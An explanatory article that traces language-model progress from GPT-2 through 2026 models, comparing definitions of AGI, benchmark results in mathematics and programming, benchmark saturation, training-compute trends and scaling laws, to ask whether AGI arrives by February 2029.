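# From GPT-2 to AGI in ten years? The pace of language-model progress and what it implies

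## GPT-2, the ten-year mark and the meanings of AGI

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI, an AI developer in San Francisco, announced on 14 February 2019. A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Language models have improved fast enough since 2019 that forecasters now try to measure progress from GPT-2 towards AGI and extrapolate it. The ten-year mark is 14 February 2029. Whether AGI exists by then depends on how quickly the models keep improving and, more than one might expect, on how AGI is defined.

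### How GPT-2 works

Given the words "The capital of France is", a language model assigns every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next: perhaps 0.9 for "Paris", 0.01 for "Lyon" and almost nothing for "spoon". To produce text, the program picks a likely item, appends it and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Multiplying the probabilities of successive items gives the probability of a whole passage. If three successive words have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, each given the words before it, the three together have a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that describes GPT-2, writes this as p(x) = ∏ p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁), where the s are the successive symbols of a text x. These symbols, called tokens, are often fragments of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens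 and can take in at most 1,024 at a time.

A neural network computes the probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions, whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion of them. Before training, the parameters are close to random, and so are the predictions. The training program runs real text through the network, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 GB of text from slightly over 8 million web pages. To find pages that people had thought worth reading, the team followed links that had earned at least three points from users of the discussion site Reddit.

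None of that training text came with instructions to translate or to answer questions. In 2019 the usual way to build a translation system was to collect thousands of labelled examples, train on them, and start again for the next task. Radford and colleagues argued that a general system has to take account of the task as well as the input, and that ordinary language can state the task. An instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French version can be written as one run of text, so a program that predicts text well enough will also predict the French. The web contains many such demonstrations, though nobody wrote them as training data. One of the paper's examples is a news item that quotes a Canadian candidate in French and then gives the English.

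A short formal argument supports this. The usual training score for a labelled task is the next-token score counted over only the answer. A model that predicted all text as well as possible would therefore also predict the answers as well as possible. Training may not get close to that ideal, however, and in preliminary experiments Radford and colleagues found that models learned tasks this way much more slowly than from labelled examples. They speculated that a large enough model would still learn them, and tested GPT-2 on several tasks without training it for any of them, a set-up known as zero-shot. GPT-2 showed some ability, though it was rudimentary on most tasks. More importantly, performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of model size, so multiplying the size by a given factor brought a similar gain each time. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications*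 (2019), OpenAI guessed that more computing power and data would bring further improvement.

OpenAI was worried about misuse, so it at first published only a much smaller version of GPT-2. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model on 5 November 2019 (ADTmag, *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019).

### Terms for training and growth

Developers now call the kind of training GPT-2 went through pre-training. It is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text. A document of 1,000 tokens provides 999 predictions to practice, each with a known answer, so nobody has to label anything.

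Post-training is any training done after pre-training to shape the model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, for example, a developer might give a model 1,000 arithmetic problems, have it produce eight answers to each, check all 8,000 with a program, and adjust the parameters to make correct answers more likely. A simpler kind of post-training already existed in 2019, when OpenAI described training GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews so that users could ask for a review with a chosen star rating.

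All of this takes arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, so multiplying two numbers and adding a third takes 2 FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ in a day, and a thousand such chips perform 8.64 × 10²⁴ in 100 days. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, so a slow computer can reach the same figure as a fast one by running for longer.

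People usually compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-2 had 1,542 million parameters and its predecessor, the original GPT, had 117 million. This is a 13-fold increase, slightly more than one order of magnitude.

### The ten-year mark

As of 6 December 2026, about 7.8 years have passed since OpenAI announced GPT-2, and about 2.2 remain until the ten-year mark. That mark is a convention, since OpenAI set no date for AGI in the announcement and nothing in the technology runs on a ten-year cycle. Counting from the full release in November 2019 would put the mark almost nine months later.

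How much nine months matters depends on the doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. In the 26 months that remain, a quantity that doubles every 12 months grows about 4.6-fold, while one that doubles every four months grows about 95-fold. An extra nine months would multiply the faster-growing quantity by a further four or five. The ten-year mark is therefore useful for measuring progress, but missing it by half a year wouldn't make a forecast wrong in any important way.

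### What would count as AGI

Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that on 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left it to users to decide whether its new model, GPT-6 Astra, met the definition. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this reply as evidence that AGI is now a marketing term.

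The term AGI is ambiguous. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* separates how general a system is from how skilled it is. The first large language models were general but not very good, while a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford care most about generality and declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. If they are right, getting from GPT-2 to AGI took about four years. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, sets a different condition, that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to consume the whole internet to learn. Today's language models don't meet that condition, however well they perform at work.

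Companies and forecasters mostly define AGI by the work it can do. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is probably the best-known definition from any leading lab, but it is vague in several ways. "Most" could mean 51% or 95%, "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones, and it does not exclude physical work.

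The Forecasting Research Institute needed a tighter definition for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters. In the spring 2026 round, covered in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI means a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, measured against people's 2025 performance. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

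A footnote to the same publication defines the system differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best tax lawyer in a country is harder to beat than one who is better than nine in ten. The panel also forecast the year in which more than half of its own members would agree that the system exists, which may be later than the year it arrives because experts may take a while to agree.

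The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely stopped using the word AGI. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead uses a sequence of narrower milestones. Each has a test that supposes the AI is placed in the present day, which keeps the basis for comparison fixed.

The lowest milestone that matters for the ten-year question is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes it as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the precise test, the AI works alone with 5% of the company's computing power and must match what the human programmers would get done without AI.

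The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) comes next and applies the same comparison to research. In the November 2026 wording from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A SAR must also qualify as an AC.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and it is the milestone closest to what most people mean by AGI. To qualify, a system given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare must be able to fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It does not have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

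A system can easily meet one of these definitions and fail another. One that writes all the code at an AI company but cannot draft a sound contract or plan an audit is an AC, but it fails both the LEAP definition and TED-AI. A system that beats nine professionals in ten on 92% of the tasks in every office occupation, is sold to anyone and costs less than a salary meets the LEAP definition. But if the other 8% includes something essential to each job, the system fully automates no job and so falls short of TED-AI. It might not even be a SAR if it cannot choose which experiments are worth running.

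A system can also be a TED-AI without meeting LEAP's definition. A company might keep its TED-AI for internal use, which would fail LEAP's requirement of commercial availability. Or it might charge $400 for work that an accountant does in an hour for $50, which is eight times the human cost and over the limit. Under OpenAI's wording, a system that outperformed people at 60% of valuable work could qualify years before a company built a TED-AI.

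Some definitions of AGI are based on economic results instead of ability. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, cites thresholds of $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in the world economy. Either could be reached long after a capable system exists, because firms take time to reorganise around a technology. The profit threshold could also be reached before AGI, since a company does not need AGI to make $100 billion.

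### Three ways to extend a trend

Even with the definition settled, a forecast from past progress needs an assumption about the shape of the trend. Suppose scores on an invented test stood at 10 at the end of 2025 and at 20 at the end of 2026. Under linear growth the score gains the same amount each year, here 10 points. Under exponential growth it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, so it goes on doubling every 12 months. Under faster-than-exponential growth (forecasters often write "superexponential") the doublings themselves get shorter. Say each takes three quarters as long as the one before: nine months, then six and three quarters, and so on. All three curves pass exactly through both known points, and then they reach higher scores at these dates:

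| Score | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | end of 2028 | end of 2027 | end of September 2027 |
| 80 | end of 2032 | end of 2028 | April 2028 |
| 160 | end of 2040 | end of 2029 | September 2028 |
| 320 | end of 2056 | end of 2030 | January 2029 |

If AGI took a score of 320, only the fastest curve would reach that by the ten-year mark, with less than a month to spare. An earlier score, from the end of 2024, would be 0 on the linear curve, 5 on the exponential one and about 5.8 on the fastest. That would make the linear curve easy to rule out, but 5 and 5.8 would be hard to tell apart on a noisy test, and those two curves reach 320 almost two years apart.

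The faster curve's doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into three years, and the score reaches infinity at the end of 2029. For most quantities, this means the curve has to break down earlier. The AI Futures Project defends such a curve for one measure, the length of task that an AI can complete, arguing that a system better than people at tasks of every length would have no finite limit on this measure. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the setting that controls this choice of curve in the AI Futures Project's model can by itself move the arrival of an AC from 2028 to 2049.

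Partly for that reason, in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added a measure that depends less on the shape. It is called coding uplift, and it is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version of their method assumes exponential growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three, put current uplift at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of eight months, the same calculation gives June 2029, just past the ten-year mark.

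A linear extrapolation can be less cautious than an exponential one. In November, Lifland and colleagues got an earlier date for SAR from a linear extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, than from an exponential extrapolation of the speed-ups that AI company staff report. Steady gains on a scale can reflect exponential growth in something else, as when GPT-2's test results rose by similar steps with each multiplication of the model's size.

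## What language models could do, from GPT-2 to late 2026

No single test works well for all the models from GPT-2 to late 2026. GPT-2 would score almost nothing on the tests that still separate the 2026 models, and those models get close to full marks on many older tests. Most of the record therefore comes from different tests, each covering a short period. Mathematics and programming are the two abilities that one can track over nearly the whole period.

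### GPT-2 (2019): text that stayed on topic

GPT-2 could continue a text coherently for about a page, which earlier models could not, though getting a good page took a few tries. OpenAI found that about half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but that samples on technical subjects could be poor. GPT-2 sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

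GPT-2's test results were weaker than its prose. Radford and colleagues gave it a passage and part of a conversation about it, then had it answer the next question. It scored 55 on F1, which measures word overlap with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 100. People score about 89. GPT-2 also seemed to rely on shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. Its summaries of news articles barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article.

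GPT-2 answered 4.1% of factual trivia questions correctly. Alec Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions and got 14 right, so the test was hard. Systems that could look up the answers scored 30 to 50%.

### GPT-3 (2020): learning a task from examples in the prompt

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It made few-shot prompting work. For example, a user who wants a translation writes ten English sentences, each followed by its French version, then adds an eleventh English sentence for the model to translate. The examples are only part of the input, so they don't change the model's parameters or affect the next prompt unless the user includes them again.

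Radford's team had already tried this with GPT-2, but its French translations were slightly worse than those made by swapping each word for its dictionary equivalent. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit within its 2,048-token limit. Larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones did. On the reading test where GPT-2 had scored 55, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85 with several. On the trivia test, GPT-3 scored 29.9%, up from GPT-2's 4.1%.

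The early mathematics tests were of basic arithmetic. Brown's team gave GPT-3 2,000 random problems of each type, after showing it some examples with answers. It got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of four-digit problems and a tenth of five-digit ones. It got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right. A smaller version with 13 billion parameters got about half of the two-digit additions right, and versions closer to GPT-2's size got fewer than one in five.

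GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the web and might have seen the sums before, so the team searched the training text for the three-digit test problems. They found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's mistakes also looked like mistakes in calculation, since it often failed to carry a 1.

It is less clear whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples or only recognised tasks it had met in training, a question Brown and colleagues left open. Their best evidence for learning comes from artificial puzzles that are unlikely to appear on the web. In one, the model has to restore a word whose letters are separated by random punctuation or spaces. GPT-3 solved about 8% of these with no examples and 67% with a hundred. But no version of the model could restore a word spelled backwards, however many examples it had.

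Readers could barely tell GPT-3's short news articles from ones written by people. In an experiment with about 80 Americans, participants judged correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They spotted the articles of a deliberately bad model 86% of the time. But GPT-3 was still poor at judging whether one sentence implies another.

The evidence on programming from 2020 is mostly anecdotal. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, mentions JavaScript tutorials that the model wrote, with code that mostly worked. The essay also calls it odd that the standard language benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks on which researchers compare models, gave so little hint of what GPT-3 could write. The same complaint recurred with later generations of models.

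### Written working and ChatGPT (2022)

Early language models did roughly the same amount of calculation for every token, so a model that had to answer immediately had to do all the arithmetic in one go. In 2022 researchers found that models did better when they wrote out their working before the answer, a method known as chain-of-thought prompting. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021, since updated) describes two versions. The user can include working in the few-shot examples for the model to imitate, or add "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

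To multiply 48 by 37, for instance, a model can write 48 × 30 = 1,440, then 48 × 7 = 336, then 1,440 + 336 = 1,776. Each line becomes part of the input for the next, so the model only has to do one small step at a time.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had post-trained using people's ratings of its answers so that it would respond to a request instead of continuing the text. A model that has only been pre-trained might follow a question with more questions, because web pages often list questions together.

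That year Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, GPT-3.5 could answer questions about this with some consistency within a few months, and GPT-4 answered them easily.

METR estimated that GPT-3.5 could complete programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds (reported in Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on models up to that time, puts their accuracy on competition mathematics below 10%, even after extra training. Slightly rewording a school-style problem could change a model's answer even when the solution stayed the same, and irrelevant details made GPT-3 less accurate.

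### GPT-4 (2023): examinations

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It could pass many written exams and outscored most high-school students on college entrance tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from astronomy to international law, it scored 86.4%, about twice GPT-3's 43.9%.

It also solved the Winograd schemas, which researchers in the 2010s had regarded as a test of real understanding. A typical one is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the model has to work out what "it" refers to. In 2019, GPT-2 got 70.7% of these right. Guessing would get about 50%, and people score above 92%.

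GPT-4 failed at problems that needed more than a few steps. It did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with a doctorate in the field can mostly answer but other people mostly can't, even with half an hour on Google. By 80,000 Hours' rough estimate, its successor GPT-4o could reason usefully for about a minute before its mistakes built up or it went off topic.

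### The first reasoning models (late 2024)

Mistakes build up quickly in a long chain of reasoning. If each step is right 95% of the time and the steps fail independently, a 20-step chain is entirely right only 36% of the time. At 99.5% per step, that rises to 90%. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model, meaning a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reproduced many of o1's results in January 2025. Its model also learned to go back when something was wrong, so an error no longer had to ruin the whole chain.

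o1 scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, about as well as people with doctorates, and its working could usefully run for the equivalent of about an hour. In programming it reached tasks that take people about 40 minutes.

It could solve hardly any problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with mathematicians to be much harder than school or university exams. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest ones take several days. The model has to submit a short program that returns the answer, so guessing rarely helps. Roughly the easiest quarter of the original problems were close to the level of the mathematical olympiads, the international contests for school students.

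In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, its next reasoning model, had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. o3 had also saturated the older mathematics benchmarks, meaning that scores were too high to separate the best models. Less than two years before, a survey published in early 2023 had put accuracy on competition problems below 10%.

### GPT-5 and agents (2025)

By 2025 developers were increasingly running models as agents, which work in many steps and use tools. The model writes an instruction, such as a command to run some code. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model uses it to choose the next step. Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath this way. The model can write and run Python programs and change its approach based on the output, within a limit of a million tokens, nearly a thousand times what GPT-2 could take in.

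GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, could complete programming tasks that take people about three hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest benchmark, had risen to 53% by the end of 2025.

In mathematics, GPT-5 was strong but erratic. FrontierMath has three tiers of problems that range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and a fourth tier of research-level problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a version that reasons for longer, solved six of the fourth-tier problems, or 13%. A second run also solved six, but not all the same ones, so the two runs together solved eight. One of the problems it solved in both runs was one that no other model had solved.

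Repeated attempts raised scores only up to a point. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times and counted each problem it solved at least once. The share solved was levelling off below 50%. Including all recorded runs by other models raised it to 57%, and the researcher guessed that further runs would never bring it to 70%.

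Errors in the test may have been part of the reason. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. A correct solution is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so if a third of the problems were broken, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%, close to the ceiling the researcher had guessed.

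### The strongest models of 2026

Todd, who also wrote the 80,000 Hours article, puts the best score on FrontierMath at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The two scores probably come from different versions, because Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark in June after finding errors in 42% of the problems. If a third of the original problems were unanswerable, a score of 40% was about 60% of the maximum possible. On that assumption, the best score rose from about 60% to 94% in nine months, which is still very fast but a smaller rise than the raw scores suggest.

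Corrections explain even less of the rise on the fourth tier. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, scored 97.6% on that tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That matches solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. Epoch AI had corrected 12 of the tier's original problems and removed 7. Even if all 19 had been impossible to get right in 2025, the six problems GPT-5 Pro solved would have been only about a fifth of the rest.

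OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems, which is a reason to be careful with its own scores. But the rise in scores is real. Five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro had solved came from the part OpenAI could not see, and Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, scored 87.8% on the fourth tier in OpenAI's table.

In programming, GPT-3 could write short tutorials with code that mostly worked. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 held the record in early 2026, when METR estimated that it could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours. One of METR's tasks, which takes people about eight hours, is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips, without breaking any of the program's functions.

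Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then scored well above the trend on a composite of many benchmarks, according to 80,000 Hours. In the same year, AI systems found software vulnerabilities that human experts had missed for decades.

GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on some programming tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent must complete jobs by typing commands into a computer, it scored 57.9%, up from 37.3%. On SRE-Bench, where the model must work out what a compiled program does without its source code, it scored 88%, up from 55.9%.

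Long jobs also depend on memory. Earlier systems summarised their work whenever they ran out of room, and a summary might leave out why a fix had failed. Astra can keep notes and search the earlier text. Latent Space, a technology newsletter with early access, ran more than 20 billion tokens through Astra and judged that it could do the whole job of an AI engineer, including choosing and training models. This is the opinion of enthusiastic early users, and Astra still failed about four in ten Terminal-Bench tasks.

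Astra did well in unfamiliar settings too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. At its launch, the best frontier model was Opus 4.6, released that February, which scored 0.50%. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Only the first score is comparable with other models' scores in the standard set-up, but the gap between the two suggests that much of Astra's shortfall there was due to a lack of memory.

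### Open problems in mathematics

Even the hardest FrontierMath problem has an answer that somebody already knows, whereas an open problem may have no short answer and may need an idea that nobody has had. Todd had expected a larger gap between the two, but in 2026 AI went from solving FrontierMath problems to solving open problems within months.

One example concerns the gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians suspect that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by only 2, as 11 and 13 do, but for more than a decade the best they could prove was that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 246. Julia Stadlmann then reduced this bound to 240. When OpenAI launched Astra, it published a proof, produced with the model's help, that lowers the bound to 186. It also published a result on unusually large gaps between primes, improving a term that had not been improved for more than 80 years.

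According to Todd, AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The problem is whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, always stay smooth in three dimensions. In October, AI solved hundreds of other important open problems, many of them decades old.

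Epoch AI had meanwhile started a collection of 50 unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. Every solution is new mathematics, so a low score on this test means something different from a low score on FrontierMath. AI had solved six of the problems by September, according to 80,000 Hours, whereas in 2019 models of GPT-2's size could not reliably add two-digit numbers.

### Saturation

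MMLU shows how a benchmark becomes less useful as models improve. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that always gave the true answer would score around 93%. Leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, where differences may be noise, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results, as Lee explains.

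Scores on GPQA Diamond rose in the same way, but faster. GPT-4 scored close to chance in 2023, o1 reached 70% in late 2024, and Astra reached 96% in September 2026. The six models in OpenAI's launch table, one of them a small, fast model from Google, all scored between 92.6% and 96%.

Scores near the top and bottom of a test can hide progress even when nothing is wrong with the questions. Suppose that a model's chance of solving a problem is 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)), where a is the model's ability and d is the problem's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal. If five models released a year apart have abilities of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, their scores on a test whose problems all have difficulty 0 will be about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Ability rises by the same amount every year, but someone who looked only at the scores would see a slow start, two years of rapid progress and then a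 plateau.

Comparing GPT-2 with Astra therefore requires linking several tests through models that took more than one of them. MMLU separates GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPQA barely distinguishes between models below GPT-4, but it separates GPT-4 from o1. FrontierMath separates o1 from later models. GPT-4 links MMLU to GPQA, and o1 links GPQA to FrontierMath.

This method gives a clear order of the models, but the distances between them are less certain. A model that scores near the bottom of a test could be slightly or far too weak for it, and its score would be almost the same. An error in one link also affects every comparison that depends on that link. METR reduces the problem by using tasks that take people from seconds to many hours, so one scale covers most of the period, though Opus 4.6 was already close to the scale's upper end.

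### Which step was the largest

Scores on the reading test rose most from GPT-2 to GPT-3, by up to 30 points. MMLU scores rose most from GPT-3 to GPT-4, by 42.5 points. The largest gain on GPQA came between GPT-4 and o1, and the largest on the fourth tier of FrontierMath came between GPT-5 Pro and the models of 2026. Scores on a test jump most when the models pass through its range of difficulty, so which leap looks biggest depends mostly on the test.

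Mathematics and programming together give a better view of what the models could do. The programming column shows METR's estimates, as Lee reports them. A dash means that no comparable figure is available.

| Model | Date | Mathematics | Programming tasks, in human working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Models of its size mostly failed at two-digit addition | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | All two-digit additions, a tenth of five-digit ones | – |
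| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | Models of the time under 10% on competition problems | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | 4 minutes |
| o1 | Late 2024 | Hardly any of FrontierMath | 40 minutes |
| o3 | December 2024 (announced) | About 25% of FrontierMath | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 13% of FrontierMath's fourth tier (GPT-5 Pro) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% of the corrected fourth tier, and new results on open problems | – |

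In programming, the largest increase between neighbouring entries is 15-fold, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, but that step spans almost four years and skips GPT-3. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 8-fold. The next three steps shrank from 10-fold to 4.5-fold to 4-fold, but the time each took also fell, from about 21 months to 8 to 6.

The length of task that models could complete grew 120-fold in the 49 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, but even 5 hours would mean a 75-fold gain, still a faster rate than before GPT-4. So at least on this measure, progress did not slow after GPT-4, though developers spread it over more releases.

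Some of the disappointment with GPT-5 probably came from comparing it with o3, which OpenAI had announced only eight months earlier. The improvement over o3 was modest, but between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the length of programming task that models could complete rose from four minutes to three hours, a factor of 45.

The size of the most recent step is harder to measure. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra gained 1.4 points on GPQA, where there was little left to gain, and 42 points on Terminal-Bench Science. On the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's launch table showed Astra only 0.3 points ahead of Sol and 4.5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1.

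## Where the gains came from

Language models improved after GPT-2 because developers trained them with more computation, used it more efficiently, and from 2024 trained them to work through a problem before answering. Researchers can estimate the amount of computation fairly well. The other gains are much harder to measure, and estimates for better algorithms and data range from about 1.5x to 60x a year.

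### Training compute

Most developers keep their training compute secret, so researchers estimate it. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives C = 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 leaves out how long the training lasted. A common guess is ten passes over the text, or about 100 billion tokens. With GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, that gives 6 × 1.5 billion × 100 billion = 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The true figure could easily be three times higher or lower.

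When a developer doesn't disclose N and D, Epoch AI estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, or by working backwards from test scores. For *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, it tried the test-score method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-2 |
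|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 10²¹ | 1 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 300 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20,000 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500,000 |
| Claude Mythos | 2026 | about 10²⁷ | about a million |

The figures for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4 come from Epoch AI. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the largest training run that Epoch AI names in its summary of findings. The Mythos figure is much less reliable because it is a guess at what Anthropic could have done. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum thread, calculates it by assuming that Anthropic ran the equivalent of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months at 40% of full speed.

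According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, it grew about 4.3x a year. Growth before 2020 was far faster. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, which came out only 15 months earlier. Epoch AI thinks this jump was a one-off, because language models started out small compared with the largest AI systems of other kinds and had caught up by about the time of GPT-3.

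Longer training runs explain part of the 5x. Epoch AI estimates that the time frontier models spend in training has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, which leaves about 3.6x a year for more chips and better ones. OpenAI's disclosures about its electricity use give a rough idea of how much came from each. Its computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, a 9.5-fold increase. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that their computing capacity rose about 17-fold over the same two years. Better chips therefore raised OpenAI's computing per watt about 1.3x a year, and the rest of the growth came from running more hardware.

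Growth in training compute can also be split into higher spending and better chips for the money. Training costs have risen 3.5x a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.49x as much performance each year as the year before. Multiplying the two gives compute growth of about 5.2x a year. Most of this growth comes from higher spending, so it will last only as long as developers can keep raising their budgets.

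### Scaling laws

The reason for spending so much is that the training score improves predictably with compute. This score, called the loss, is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so lower is better. As compute C rises, the loss L falls along a power law:

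L(C) = L₀ + aC^(−α)

L₀ is a floor because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find a and α by fitting the curve to models they have trained. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of up to 29 million parameters and found an α of 0.093 and a floor of 1.9.

Suppose a model on that curve has a loss of 2.9, which is 1.0 above the floor. Ten times the compute multiplies the part above the floor by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81, which lowers the loss to 2.71. Another factor of ten lowers it to 2.55. Halving the part above the floor takes 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700 times the compute, which would take 4.6 years if compute grows 5x a year. The geometric average probability that the model gives to the right token would then have risen from 5.5% to 9.1%.

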